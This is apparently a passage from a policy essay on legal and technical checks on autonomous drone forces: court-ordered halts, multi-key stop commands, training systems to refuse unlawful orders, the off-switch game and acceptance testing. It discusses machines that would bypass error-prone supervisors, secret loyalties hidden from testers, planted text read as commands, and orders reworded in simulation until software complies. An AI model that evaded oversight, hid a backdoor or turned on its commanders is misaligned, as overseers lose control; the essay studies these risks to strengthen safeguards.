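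Some later writers have claimed that the Pentagon ignored Douglas. The plaintiffs' lawyer disputes this in Just Security's *No, the Defense Department Did Not “Ignore” a Judicial Order*. He quotes a Pentagon official who wrote that same month that the department had instructions ready to send if it received the order. Nobody served the order on Schlesinger before the court overruled it, about six and a half hours later by the department's count. The lawyer is not neutral, but his account favours the side he was suing. Nobody can know whether the Pentagon would have sent the instructions, but Douglas would not have needed its cooperation if he had held a key to a drone force.

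### What each route required

To stop the bombing through the courts, the plaintiffs needed a judge willing to decide the question, appeal judges willing to let his order take effect, someone to deliver it to Schlesinger, and officers to pass it on to the air bases. The appeal judges would not let the order take effect. Time's *More Revelations on Bombing* reported that Chief Justice Warren Burger then refused to call a special session. The planes could therefore keep flying until Congress's deadline.

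To stop the bombing, Congress needed majorities in both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The majority that wanted to stop it at once therefore had to accept another 45 days of bombing. Douglas pointed out that if the courts treated the cut-off date as permission to bomb until then, a president could wage war with the support of one-third plus one of the members of one house. If everyone votes, that is 34 senators or 146 representatives.

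The appeals court treated this compromise as evidence against the plaintiffs. In *Holtzman v. Schlesinger*, Mulligan (1973) wrote for the majority that Congress had approved the bombing until 15 August by forbidding it after that date. He noted that Holtzman herself had voted against the measure because she thought it would authorise the bombing. Marshall had read the same provision as leaving open whether the earlier bombing was lawful. A legislature that sets a future date for drones to stop should therefore state in the statute whether it approves of what they do before that date.

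Judd's order worked like a stop command, and it failed because other judges blocked it. The funding cut-off worked more like an expiring authorisation, since the bombing had to end on the set date unless Congress passed a new law. But a cut-off affects an automated force less directly, because 5,000 charged drones in a warehouse could attack for some time without new money, whereas an air campaign needs new fuel, bombs and pay every week. It would be better to make the drones' digital permission expire on the statutory date, so that they cannot attack after it.

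This arrangement could also reverse the effect of the veto. If the drones' permission expires unless Congress renews it, a president who wants to keep them operating needs a majority in both houses, rather than the votes of more than a third of one house to sustain a veto. Congress tried something similar with troops in November 1973, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. The resolution generally requires a president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises their use. Presidents have disputed whether it binds them and what counts as hostilities. In 2019 and 2020 Trump vetoed resolutions to end American involvement in Yemen and to restrict action against Iran, and Congress failed to override him.

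Giving a legislator a key would be difficult in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overrule the executive without passing a bill and presenting it to the president. It would be easier in countries such as Germany, where parliament has to approve most armed deployments abroad and can withdraw its consent. A key would mainly give the German parliament a technical means of using a power it already has.

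### Three obstacles to suing over an attack

American judges often refuse to rule on military operations. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, for example, a father asked a federal court to forbid the US government from killing his son, Anwar al-Aulaqi, unless he posed an imminent threat that only lethal force could stop. Al-Aulaqi was an American cleric in Yemen whom the government accused of planning terrorist attacks, and according to press reports it had put him on a list of people to be killed. Judge John Bates dismissed the case in December 2010.

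**Standing** is the requirement that the person suing has suffered, or is about to suffer, an injury that the court can remedy. A relative can sometimes sue on someone's behalf as a "next friend". Georgetown Law's *al-Aulaqi v. Obama* explains that the relative must show that the person cannot go to court and must be truly dedicated to that person's interests. Bates found that the father had shown neither. He thought the son could have presented himself at the American embassy, which few people on a kill list would do, and he saw no sign that the son wanted the lawsuit.

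Autonomous weapons make standing harder to establish. If a drone searches 25 square kilometres for targets, nobody in that area can prove beforehand that it will select them. An automated force also has fewer service members who could sue. The appeals court in the Cambodia case accepted that a serviceman under orders to fight in a war can challenge that war, but it found that the Air Force officers no longer had such orders. If drones had flown the missions, there might have been no pilots to bring the case.

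The **political question** doctrine keeps courts from deciding matters the Constitution leaves to the other branches, or matters for which judges have no workable legal standard. Bates thought he would have to judge how dangerous al-Aulaqi was and whether there was another way to stop him. He contrasted this with detention cases, in which judges examine what the government has already done to a prisoner. He acknowledged that his conclusion was "somewhat unsettling", because it meant no court could review some decisions to kill an American abroad.

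The **state secrets** privilege lets the government withhold evidence if disclosure poses a reasonable danger to national security. In al-Aulaqi's case, the defense secretary and the heads of the intelligence community and the CIA submitted statements, some of them classified. Bates read them but did not need to rule on the privilege. The Supreme Court's leading case on the privilege, from 1953, concerned an Air Force report on a bomber crash. When the report became public decades later, the victims' families found that it described poor maintenance and argued that it contained no real secrets.

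An American drone killed al-Aulaqi in September 2011, and his father sued for damages. In 2014 another judge held that the political question doctrine did not prevent her from considering the claim, but she dismissed it because the law gave him no remedy. The father did not get a ruling on the merits either before or after the killing.

### Courts that did rule

Israel's Supreme Court took a different approach in December 2006, when it ruled on a challenge by two human rights organisations to the state's policy of killing suspected militants. Israel's rules on standing are broad, so the organisations did not have to represent anyone on a target list. The court held that such killings were lawful in some cases but not others. The army needed reliable evidence that the person was taking a direct part in hostilities, could not kill anyone it could reasonably arrest, and had to keep the expected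 harm to bystanders proportionate. An independent investigation had to follow each attack.

The judges set legal conditions and left the choice of operations to the army. But the case began in early 2002, and the killings continued during the nearly five years it was pending. The conditions would also be hard for an autonomous drone to meet, because it cannot arrest anyone or judge whether soldiers could. A person would have to decide before launch that arrest was impossible, which would largely rule out letting the drone find its own human targets.

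American courts have been more willing to restrain troops at home. In June 2025 Trump took command of 4,000 members of the California National Guard and sent troops to Los Angeles during protests against immigration enforcement. California sued, but the case moved slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). Judge Charles Breyer quickly blocked the deployment, but three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the regional appeals court, let it go ahead because they thought they owed the president great deference. On 23 December the Supreme Court ruled against Trump in a similar case from Illinois, and the troops in Los Angeles received orders to leave that month. On 23 October 2026 the same three Ninth Circuit judges ruled against him by two to one.

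Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the judges rejected the argument that courts could not review Trump's decision. They found that his claim of a rebellion fell outside a "range of honest judgment". The dissenting judge thought the court should not have ruled, because the government had wanted to drop its appeal. The law professor Ilya Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, called the ruling an important precedent with little immediate effect, since the deployment had already ended. UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful* reports that the decision binds later Ninth Circuit panels and that Guard troops were still deployed in Washington, D.C., under a different legal provision.

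California avoided the obstacles that blocked the lawsuit by al-Aulaqi's father. The governor had lost command of his National Guard troops, which gave the state standing. The statute also lists when a president may call up the Guard: during an invasion, a rebellion, or the danger of either, or when the regular forces are unable to enforce federal law. Judges could compare those conditions with events in Los Angeles, and much of the evidence was public.

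Even so, judges can be misled. In a related case, appeals judges allowed a deployment in Portland partly based on figures that the Justice Department later admitted were false. Federal drones would also weaken California's position, because the president could send them without taking any troops from the governor. The state would have to rely on other laws, such as the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in law enforcement. Congress could improve the state's chances by giving state governments an express right to sue over armed drones on their territory.

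### A special court for a whole weapons system

Al-Aulaqi's death led to proposals for a special court on targeted killing. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Angus King raised the idea in February 2013, with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court as the model. That court has 11 federal judges who meet in secret and approve surveillance requests. A similar court could read classified evidence and have a judge on call at night. The government would have to apply to it, so review would not depend on a target finding out about the list and suing.

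Jeh Johnson, who had recently stepped down as the Pentagon's top lawyer, objected that judges would be issuing death warrants after hearing only from the government. A judge's approval could also be out of date by the time of the attack. Others preferred an expert panel within the executive branch, or a court that would award damages after unlawful attacks. Reviewing an attack afterwards allows more time and better evidence, but it can protect people only from later attacks.

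No such court could approve every attack by a large automated force. If 1,000 drones each attack once an hour, they make 24,000 attacks a day. Eleven judges who each worked ten hours and spent 20 minutes on each attack could review 330. They would do better to supervise the system. Every 90 days, the army would apply to renew its permission to use the drones, and the judges would examine:

- the areas and target types in its mission authorisations
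- a random sample of attack records, including the drones' mistakes
- whether the drones had obeyed every stop command, and how quickly
- who holds the keys, and whether anyone has changed the list

The surveillance court has done comparable work. Under a 2008 statute, it reviewed general rules, rather than each target, for some programmes that collect foreign communications. In October 2011 Judge Bates, then its presiding judge, found that part of one programme violated the constitution because it also collected tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The government changed the programme. Bates had concluded that he could not review one planned killing, but he could restrain this large secret system because Congress had given him that task and standards for doing it.

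The example also shows how such a court can fail. Bates complained that, for the third time in less than three years, the government had substantially misdescribed its surveillance programmes to the court. The court rejected only about a dozen of more than 30,000 surveillance applications in its first three decades, though it sent others back for changes. A weapons court should therefore receive the records automatically, and a lawyer with security clearance should argue against the government at each renewal. Where possible, the court should narrow a permission instead of refusing it, since a refusal could leave the army without drones in the middle of a battle.

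### Five keys

A state can give several people the power to stop its weapons. Suppose a theatre commander, the defence minister, a legal panel, a duty judge and an officer of the legislature each hold a key. Any one of them could stop the weapons, but three would have to agree before the weapons resumed. The drones would store all five public keys and count the valid signatures on each command.

One secret key can also be divided among the five. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives one point on the parabola. Any three holders can calculate the secret because three points determine a parabola. Two holders learn nothing about it, since infinitely many parabolas pass through two points. However, whoever puts the points together then has the whole key. Counting separate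 signatures instead avoids this and records who agreed.

Suppose each of the five holders independently has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised through theft, bribery or threats. The chance that none is compromised is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4 per cent, so there is a chance of about 9.6 per cent that someone could wrongly stop the force. Wrongly restarting it requires at least three compromised holders. There are ten possible groups of three, so the chance of exactly three being compromised is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98². Adding the much smaller chances of four or five gives about 1 in 13,000.

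A commander may find 9.6 per cent far too high. Requiring two signatures to stop would reduce it to about 0.4 per cent, but would also make it easier for everyone to do nothing. If each holder has only an even chance of daring to act during an unlawful attack, the chance that the weapons stop is 97 per cent when one signature is needed and 81 per cent when two are. One signature is probably better inside the country, and two may be better at the front.

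Under a single-signature rule, one compromised holder could also stop the drones again each time the others restarted them. The three who agree to resume could therefore suspend that holder's key for a day. They should not be able to suspend keys indefinitely, because a captured majority could then prevent the honest holders from stopping the drones.

These figures depend heavily on the keys being compromised independently of one another. If all five holders use the same brand of signing device, a single flaw may expose every key. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a flaw would raise the chance of a wrongful restart from 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 930. If all five keys were always compromised together, 2 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrongful stop would fall to 2 per cent, but the chance of a wrongful restart would rise to 2 per cent.

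Key holders can lose their independence even if no key is stolen, because they may all read the same false intelligence report or owe their jobs to the same person. The commander and the minister both answer to the head of government, so a president who also appoints the legal panel controls three keys and can restart the drones while formally obeying the law. The five key holders should use different devices in different places, and different bodies should appoint them. At least one signature for a restart should come from someone the executive can neither appoint nor dismiss.

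### Who commands in war?

Some lawyers will argue that giving a judge a key would infringe on the president's power as commander-in-chief. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the direction of war calls for power in "a single hand". An army that must wait for a court may lose. Judges also lack the information to assess a campaign. In an earlier Vietnam case that Mulligan quoted, an appeals judge asked whether courts were to oversee the war every day from thousands of miles away.

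If Douglas had been able to stop 1,000 drones that each attacked once an hour, he would have prevented about 5,500 attacks in the five and a half hours between the release of his opinion and the call from his colleagues. That would have been a great benefit if the campaign was unlawful, but possibly a disaster if the drones were defending a town. Giving every judge a key would also be too risky. If each of 600 trial judges had a key with a one-in-1,000 chance of being compromised, there would be a 45 per cent chance that at least one key was in the wrong hands.

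One reply is that courts have overruled presidents in wartime. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Harry Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War. Douglas argued that a president who may not unlawfully take property surely may not unlawfully take lives. The plaintiffs' lawyer in the Cambodia case adds that neither the government's lawyers nor any judge had suggested the military could ignore a court order.

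A judge can also decide whether an operation is legally authorised without deciding whether it is wise. Whether a president's term has expired and whether a statute forbids attacks after 15 August are legal questions, unlike whether to bomb a bridge on Tuesday or Thursday. Some cases are harder to classify, and the judges in the Cambodia case disagreed about whether the bombing raised a legal question they could decide. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by listing the questions that the court may decide.

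Separate rules for operations at home and abroad would answer much of the objection that court-ordered halts could lose battles. For operations abroad, the court would rule only on whether the law authorised them, and the government would have, say, 48 hours to appeal before a halt took effect. Judge Judd allowed about that long in 1973 when he ordered an end to the bombing of Cambodia. Such a rule would not have saved anyone there, because the appeals court suspended his order within those two days.

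In domestic deployments, a court order to halt the weapons would take effect at once and last until the appeal was over, except for defences against incoming missiles. Under this rule, the Ninth Circuit could not have let the Los Angeles deployment continue while it considered the case. The judges later agreed with Breyer, so the rule would have produced the right result six months sooner, but if his order had been mistaken, the rule would have enforced it for just as long.

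A president would try to escape the home rule by declaring an invasion, and sometimes the invasion will be real. The duty judge should therefore have to confirm that a district is a combat zone before the army can apply the foreign rule there. The legislature could also confirm it, unless drones are keeping it from meeting. Judges could still side with the president, especially if he appointed most of them. That is a good reason to let any of the five holders stop drones inside the country.

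## Training systems to recognise lawful authority and refuse unlawful orders

An off-switch protects people only if a key-holder learns of an unlawful attack, can still reach the drones and dares to stop them. A president who had detained the duty judge and locked the legislature's staff out of their offices might keep the drones flying for days. Amodei also suggests training the systems themselves to respond to legitimate oversight. That could still help in such a case, because the software would refuse the order, much as states already expect soldiers to refuse unlawful orders.

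### What the law asks of a soldier

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, excuses people who commit crimes under orders only if they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

American military law has a similar test. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, obedience is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. But courts may presume an order is lawful, so soldiers disobey at their own risk unless the order is plainly criminal.

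This is a narrow duty. Article 33 removes an excuse after the crime and does not itself require anyone to refuse an order. It also applies only to crimes that the court can try. If a president whose term has expired orders troops to lock the doors of parliament without hurting anyone, obeying is probably not such a crime, and a lieutenant at the doors may be unable to tell whether the term has expired. A machine that met exactly the soldier's standard would refuse to massacre the legislators but might well lock them out.

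Soldiers are a useful check on unlawful orders partly because they don't all respond to an order in the same way. In October 1956 an Israeli battalion commander ordered his border police to shoot Arab villagers who were out after a curfew, although many were at work and had not heard of it. At Kafr Qasim one platoon obeyed and killed nearly 50 people. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same order but let the villagers go home.

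If 5,000 drones run the same software and one would accept an unlawful order, they all would. A president's staff planning a coup could also test the order on a copy of the software in a simulator and reword it until the copy complied. Testing the order on human platoon commanders would reveal the plan.

### Fixed rules, law-following systems and systems that ask

The simplest way to build in refusal is to store a few legal rules as code, such as never attacking a vehicle marked with a red cross. The limits in the river-crossing authorisation are rules of this kind. They run on a cheap chip, and testers can check them one by one, but the people who write them have to foresee every case, since a rule that protects the parliament building doesn't protect legislators who meet in a hotel.

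*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for AI agents that follow the law in general. Today's leading AI systems can read statutes and judgments directly, with some reliability, and look up changes, so programmers don't have to translate each statute into code, as legal scholars used to assume they would. A law-following system would serve its user but refuse to break the law. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

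In their example, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. She sends the order through an AI adviser, bypassing any officer who might object. Human subordinates would have to fear prosecution for murder, whereas an AI henchman would consider only the risk to the president, who might be immune.

A small attack drone could not follow the law in this sense. It has a camera, a program that recognises targets and perhaps a signature check, but it cannot interpret a judgment. The law-following software would have to run in the coordinating system, and the drones would have to accept tasks only from that system.

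In another design, the system pauses the attack when two orders conflict or one looks unlawful, and asks someone entitled to decide, such as the duty judge. Detecting a conflict is easier than resolving it, but this design needs a working communications link and someone available to answer. An army could combine all of these designs, with fixed rules in the drones and a law-following coordinator that asks a human whenever it cannot settle the matter.

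### When the law is unclear

A law-following system needs some way to decide doubtful cases. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a system relying on its own reading of the law may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignores the chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence.

Many rules that bind a government never come before a court. A judge dismissed the lawsuit over Anwar al-Aulaqi, the American cleric on the reported kill list, without deciding whether killing him was lawful. A system trained to predict court rulings could correctly predict that dismissal, yet it might learn to treat every order that nobody can challenge as permitted. This problem would be worst in secret operations.

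Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that intent is hard to apply to AI systems, and that actions that are harmless when a person does them can do damage at a machine's speed and scale. One police officer may lawfully watch a legislator's house from the street, but 1,000 drones following every legislator home could do harm. To deal with intent, O'Keefe and colleagues ask, as a working assumption, whether a human who did the same thing would probably be breaking the law, but the problem of scale needs new laws.

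*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, explains that the idea of law-following AI builds on the law of agency, which developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. Supporters of the idea remain cautious, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call such systems only "plausibly desirable".

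### Training on written principles

Developers can't install a duty in a language model the way they install a speed limit in a lorry. They write down principles and train the model on many examples of applying them. Anthropic published an influential version of this method, called constitutional AI, in 2022. For a coordinating system it might work like this:

1. The model responds to a difficult order, such as one to plan drone patrols that keep legislators in their homes.
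2. It criticises its own response using a written principle, for example that it must not help anyone evade a court ruling, and rewrites the response.
3. Developers train the model on the rewritten responses.
4. The model compares pairs of new responses and picks the one that fits the principles better.
5. These choices train a scoring program, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

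Training a model to refuse unlawful orders produces a tendency spread across billions of numbers, which an inspector cannot read as a rule. The model may refuse orders worded like its training examples but accept the same plan in military jargon. O'Keefe and colleagues note that such training techniques frequently fail even in leading models, so a developer who sincerely wants a law-following system may not get one. Only testing can show how often the system obeys an order it should refuse.

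Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is the best-known set of such principles. Anthropic writes that Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people gained power by a fair process or by fraud or coercion, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly.

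These questions are sensible for a chatbot asked to draft a plan. They are harder for a weapon, because people disagree in good faith about whether an election was fair, and a drone force should not settle that dispute. The constitution is more useful on what Claude may do when it objects. Claude may decline openly, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist a shutdown. If somebody steals the model, it should withdraw its help and become passive.

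The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that it trains some specialised models that do not fully fit the document. The constitution therefore contains no commitment about models for the military. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security agencies and advertised that they refused less often when handling classified material. Developers can reduce refusals for a customer with a legitimate need, such as an analyst who has to discuss a captured war plan with the model, but a government could also ask them to remove refusals it finds inconvenient.

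In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought worry about AI systems that are loyal only to the head of government, and about systems with secret loyalties. Someone with access to the training could make a system behave normally, and refuse unlawful orders in every test, until the person it secretly serves gives a signal. They recommend that AI systems follow the law, that several independent groups try to make the systems misbehave, and that auditors search the training data and code for secret loyalties.

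They also want governments to buy military systems from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of them to stage a coup. These may be their best proposals for an automated force, because neither relies on the machine's judgment. Buying from several suppliers would also restore a little of the variety that saved the villagers near Kafr Qasim, if the suppliers do not all build on the same model.

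### A commander, a court order and a disputed reversal

Suppose that at 14:00 a commander orders a coordinating system to destroy a fuel depot. At 14:02 a signed order from the duty judge arrives, forbidding attacks in that district until Friday. At 14:03 the commander says an appeals court has just overturned it. That could well be true. In 1973 an appeals court suspended Judge Judd's ban on bombing Cambodia on the day it was due to take effect.

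A system that halts and asks would go through these steps:

1. It confirms that the judge's order is genuine and current, and that the depot is inside the district.
2. It looks for a signed reversal from a higher court and finds none. The commander's key can order attacks but cannot lift a court's ban.
3. It holds the attack, keeps the drones circling and shows the commander which signature is missing.
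4. It asks the duty judge and the appeals court for the current order, over separate links.
5. If a signed reversal arrives, it carries out the attack. If none does, it sends the drones home before their batteries run low.
6. It records every message, so that investigators can see who claimed what and when.

The alternatives are to obey the commander at once or to act against the commander, for example by locking the headquarters out of the system:

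| System | If the court order has been overturned | If the commander is lying or mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the commander | A lawful attack, on time | An unlawful attack |
| Halts and asks | A lawful attack, late or not at all | No attack |
| Acts against the commander | A lawful commander loses control of the force in battle | No attack, but the machine has chosen who commands |

Suppose the commander is right in 90 of 100 such conflicts. The obedient system makes ten unlawful attacks. The one that asks makes none, but it delays 90 lawful attacks, and if one answer in five comes too late, it misses 18 of them. In the capital, few people would accept ten unlawful attacks to save 18 lawful ones. The choice is harder at the front if each depot left standing fuels an enemy advance. Appeals courts could reduce the number of missed attacks by signing their reversals electronically and sending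 them straight to the weapons.

A system could do all this without understanding the constitution, because it only has to compare signatures against a list of who can overrule whom. An order that no court has considered yet is a harder case. Suppose three captured key-holders sign an authorisation that adds a hotel where the legislature is meeting to the target list. The signatures are valid, so the drones would accept the order. Only a system that could work out what the attack would do, and recognise that the law forbids it, would have grounds to refuse.

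### Refusing and taking sides

A system that wrongly refuses an order deprives the army of an attack that soldiers can often carry out themselves, but if it wrongly turns on its commander, people may die and nobody may be able to regain control. Refusing also takes less knowledge, because the system needs only a serious doubt about one order. Before it could rightly help one side against the other, it would have to know who lawfully governs the country.

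The same difference matters when somebody deceives the system. An enemy who tricks a weapon into fighting its own commander gains the use of it, whereas tricking it into refusing orders only gains a pause. A developer's mistake in training would also do more harm if it made the weapon fight its commander than if it made the weapon refuse. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, suggests that military AI systems could sit out ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to the human military.

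However, doing nothing can also help one side. If plotters have 2,000 loyal soldiers and the parliament's only defence is its drones, the plotters can take the building if the drones do nothing. Missile defences should again be exempt. The system could also automatically message all five key-holders whenever it refuses. Engineers would fix the recipients beforehand, so the system would not choose whom to alert, and people would decide whether to defend the parliament.

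### The off-switch game

A machine designed to achieve a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off-switch alone. In the paper's model, the machine tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

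Suppose an attack has a 95 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the overseer and a 5 per cent chance of being worth −20, perhaps because the lorry turns out to carry refugees. Not attacking is worth 0. Attacking at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 on average. An overseer who never errs would allow every good attack and stop every bad one, so deferring to the overseer is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average. The machine therefore does better by keeping its off-switch, even though it is 95 per cent sure that the attack is good.

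Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*. Wrongly stopped good attacks cost 9.5*e* on average, and wrongly allowed bad ones cost 1*e*. Deferring is then worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, which is more than 8.5 only if *e* is below about 9.5 per cent. The limit depends heavily on how sure the machine is:

| Chance that the attack is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate below which deferring pays |
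|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | None |

A machine that is certain what its overseer wants gains nothing by deferring and loses something whenever the overseer errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses that the machine cannot always rely on the human to be rational. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a machine with an imperfect overseer will keep its off-switch only if it is uncertain what the overseer wants.

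The flat error rate is a simplification. In the 2016 model, the human errs less often when more is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive. But tired supervisors with five seconds per image may not become more accurate as the stakes rise. At the error rate of about 50 per cent that Holbrook and colleagues measured, deferring is worth only 4.25, half as much as attacking at once, so a weapon that made this calculation would bypass its supervisors because they erred too often.

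Developers could try to prevent this by building more uncertainty into the machine's judgements. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A coordinating system that pairs 1,000 drones with hundreds of targets can choose from a very large number of actions.

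The model also assumes a single decision and a human who is the machine's only source of information. If the machine could learn what the human wants in another way, it might disable the off-switch first and find out afterwards. Most importantly for an automated army, the model includes only one human, whose wishes define what is good. A president who wants the legislators dead can be rational in this model. The machine would propose the attack, the president would allow it, and the off-switch would have worked as designed. The game explains why a machine might accept correction from its overseer, but not how it should choose between a president and a court.

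A weapon should not have to calculate whether obeying a stop command is worthwhile. A separate circuit that locks the warhead avoids this calculation because it works regardless of what the targeting software computes. Estimates of uncertainty are more useful before an attack, when a system that is uncertain about a lorry can flag it for a supervisor to check.

### The freedom not to shoot

A weapon that refused every unlawful order would still carry out every lawful one. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that this alone justifies requiring a human who can intervene in each attack. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to, and the paper argues that much mercy depends on this freedom. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons may be more precise than soldiers and follow the law better.

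Their best example comes from George Orwell, who had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier while fighting in the Spanish Civil War. The soldier was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell held his fire, partly because he was a poor shot but also because the man no longer looked to him like a "Fascist", only like a fellow creature. Shooting him would have been lawful, and an autonomous weapon that had identified him as a combatant would have fired.

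Critics can reply that soldiers also feel anger and cruelty, which lead them to kill people the law protects. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge this, so they base their case on choice rather than compassion. A person making the decision may decline for any reason, or for no reason anyone can explain, so the outcome remains open. They connect this freedom with human dignity.

A programmer could imitate some of this mercy by telling the weapon to spare soldiers who are undressed or bathing. That might satisfy someone who cares only about how many people survive, but probably not Shany and Shereshevsky, because the programmer would have made the choice months earlier, without seeing the soldier. An enemy who learned of the rule could also exploit it by sending soldiers to attack undressed.

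Their argument is about the battlefield, but it is also relevant to a coup. A president may have a plausible legal case for an order, such as emergency powers that a frightened legislature granted a year earlier. A law-following system might examine the statute and obey. Soldiers who know nothing about the statute may refuse because they do not want to fire on their neighbours. Machine refusal could replace a soldier's legal judgment but not this reluctance, so an army that adopts such systems should still keep people in the units that could be sent against its own population.

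### False refusals

Supporters of machine refusal reply that an imperfect check is better than none, since armies that replace soldiers with drones lose the protections that soldiers' reluctance and fear of prosecution provide. O'Keefe and colleagues add that law-following systems would let governments use AI in dangerous roles without giving up those protections. This argument is strong if a state has already decided to automate.

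How well refusal works depends on how rare unlawful orders are. Suppose one in 10,000 of a force's 24,000 daily attacks is unlawful. A system that catches 99 per cent of the unlawful attacks and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the lawful ones would make about 242 refusals a day, of which only two or three would be correct. Commanders would soon treat refusals as faults and demand an override, which would work just as well during a coup.

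The army could reduce the number of false refusals by having the system judge mission authorisations instead of individual attacks. With 50 authorisations a day, the same 1 per cent rate would produce one false refusal every two days, which a lawyer could examine properly. The fixed rules on areas and target types would still apply to individual attacks, but the system would miss an unlawful attack within a lawful mission, such as one on soldiers who had surrendered.

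A short list of forbidden acts would also help. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the constitution and the central parts of criminal law, rather than insisting that AI agents obey every law. A weapon that refuses to attack a legislature, a court or an unarmed crowd will make fewer mistakes than one that also checks procurement rules. But plotters can plan around the list if it is public.

### Lying to the machine

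Enemies will try to provoke refusals. They could paint red crosses on ammunition lorries, a long-standing war crime, or broadcast a forged judgment. Requiring digital signatures would expose the forged judgment but would not help the system detect the false red crosses. Enemies might also hide written instructions where the system's cameras will read them, since language models sometimes wrongly treat text in their input as commands. Soldiers fall for tricks too, but a trick that works on one copy of the software will work on every copy until somebody updates it.

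Lies by the weapon's own government are a greater danger. The president's staff can label the legislators in the hotel as armed insurgents and supply false intelligence reports, leading the law-following system to conclude that attacking them is lawful. The false figures in the Portland case misled appeals judges even though opposing lawyers could challenge the government, whereas a coordinating system would have only its sensors and what its owners told it.

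Soldiers outside the hotel could look through the windows and recognise faces from television. Designers could give the system a similar check by requiring evidence from at least one source that the commander's staff do not control, such as the drones' own cameras, before any attack inside the country. That would make the system harder to deceive, but it would not help if the staff could retrain the software. Any change to the training should therefore require the same signatures as a restart.

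### A veto for developers?

A company that trains a weapon to refuse unlawful orders gives its employees, whom nobody elected, a say in what an elected government's army may do. That power is uncomfortable, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses shows that governments take it seriously. The company could also be wrong about the law, or could use the weapon's refusals to bargain over a contract.

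O'Keefe and colleagues think that training AI systems on law answers much of this objection. They contrast it with training on a company's own values. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and critics accused the company of building in its employees' politics. Laws come from elected legislatures, lawyers largely agree on where to find them, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean, while ethics has no such procedure.

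But somebody still has to decide whose reading of the law the system follows. American presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch. If the system has to accept these interpretations, it cannot refuse a president who reads the law in his or her own favour. If it has to accept any single trial judge's reading, one eccentric ruling could stop the whole army. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could constitutionally require systems that refuse the president's interpretation. To avoid giving one judge too much power, they suggest sending disputes first to a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country.

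The legislature could remove most of the developer's discretion by writing the list of forbidden orders itself and having the independent panel approve the principles used in training. The developer would still know more than anyone else about how the system behaves, so outside engineers would need access to the model and its training data. A government that objected to a refusal could then ask the legislature to change the list, and would have to do so publicly.

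## Testing whether a system obeys its overseers

A legislature can list the orders that an automated force must refuse, but only tests can show whether the software refuses them. Stop commands and expiring permissions need testing too. Before an army accepts delivery, independent testers should give the system realistic orders, with dummy warheads on the drones, and count how often it responds correctly. Those who approve the weapon can then judge it by its test results as well as the developer's description.

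### An acceptance test

Testers should begin with the stop command, because nobody should give a flying drone an unlawful order before knowing that it can be stopped. For a force of 1,000 drones with a coordinating system, the test might look like this:

| Test | What testers do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command, clear radio | Send 3,000 commands at random moments in flight | Every drone locks its warhead within two seconds |
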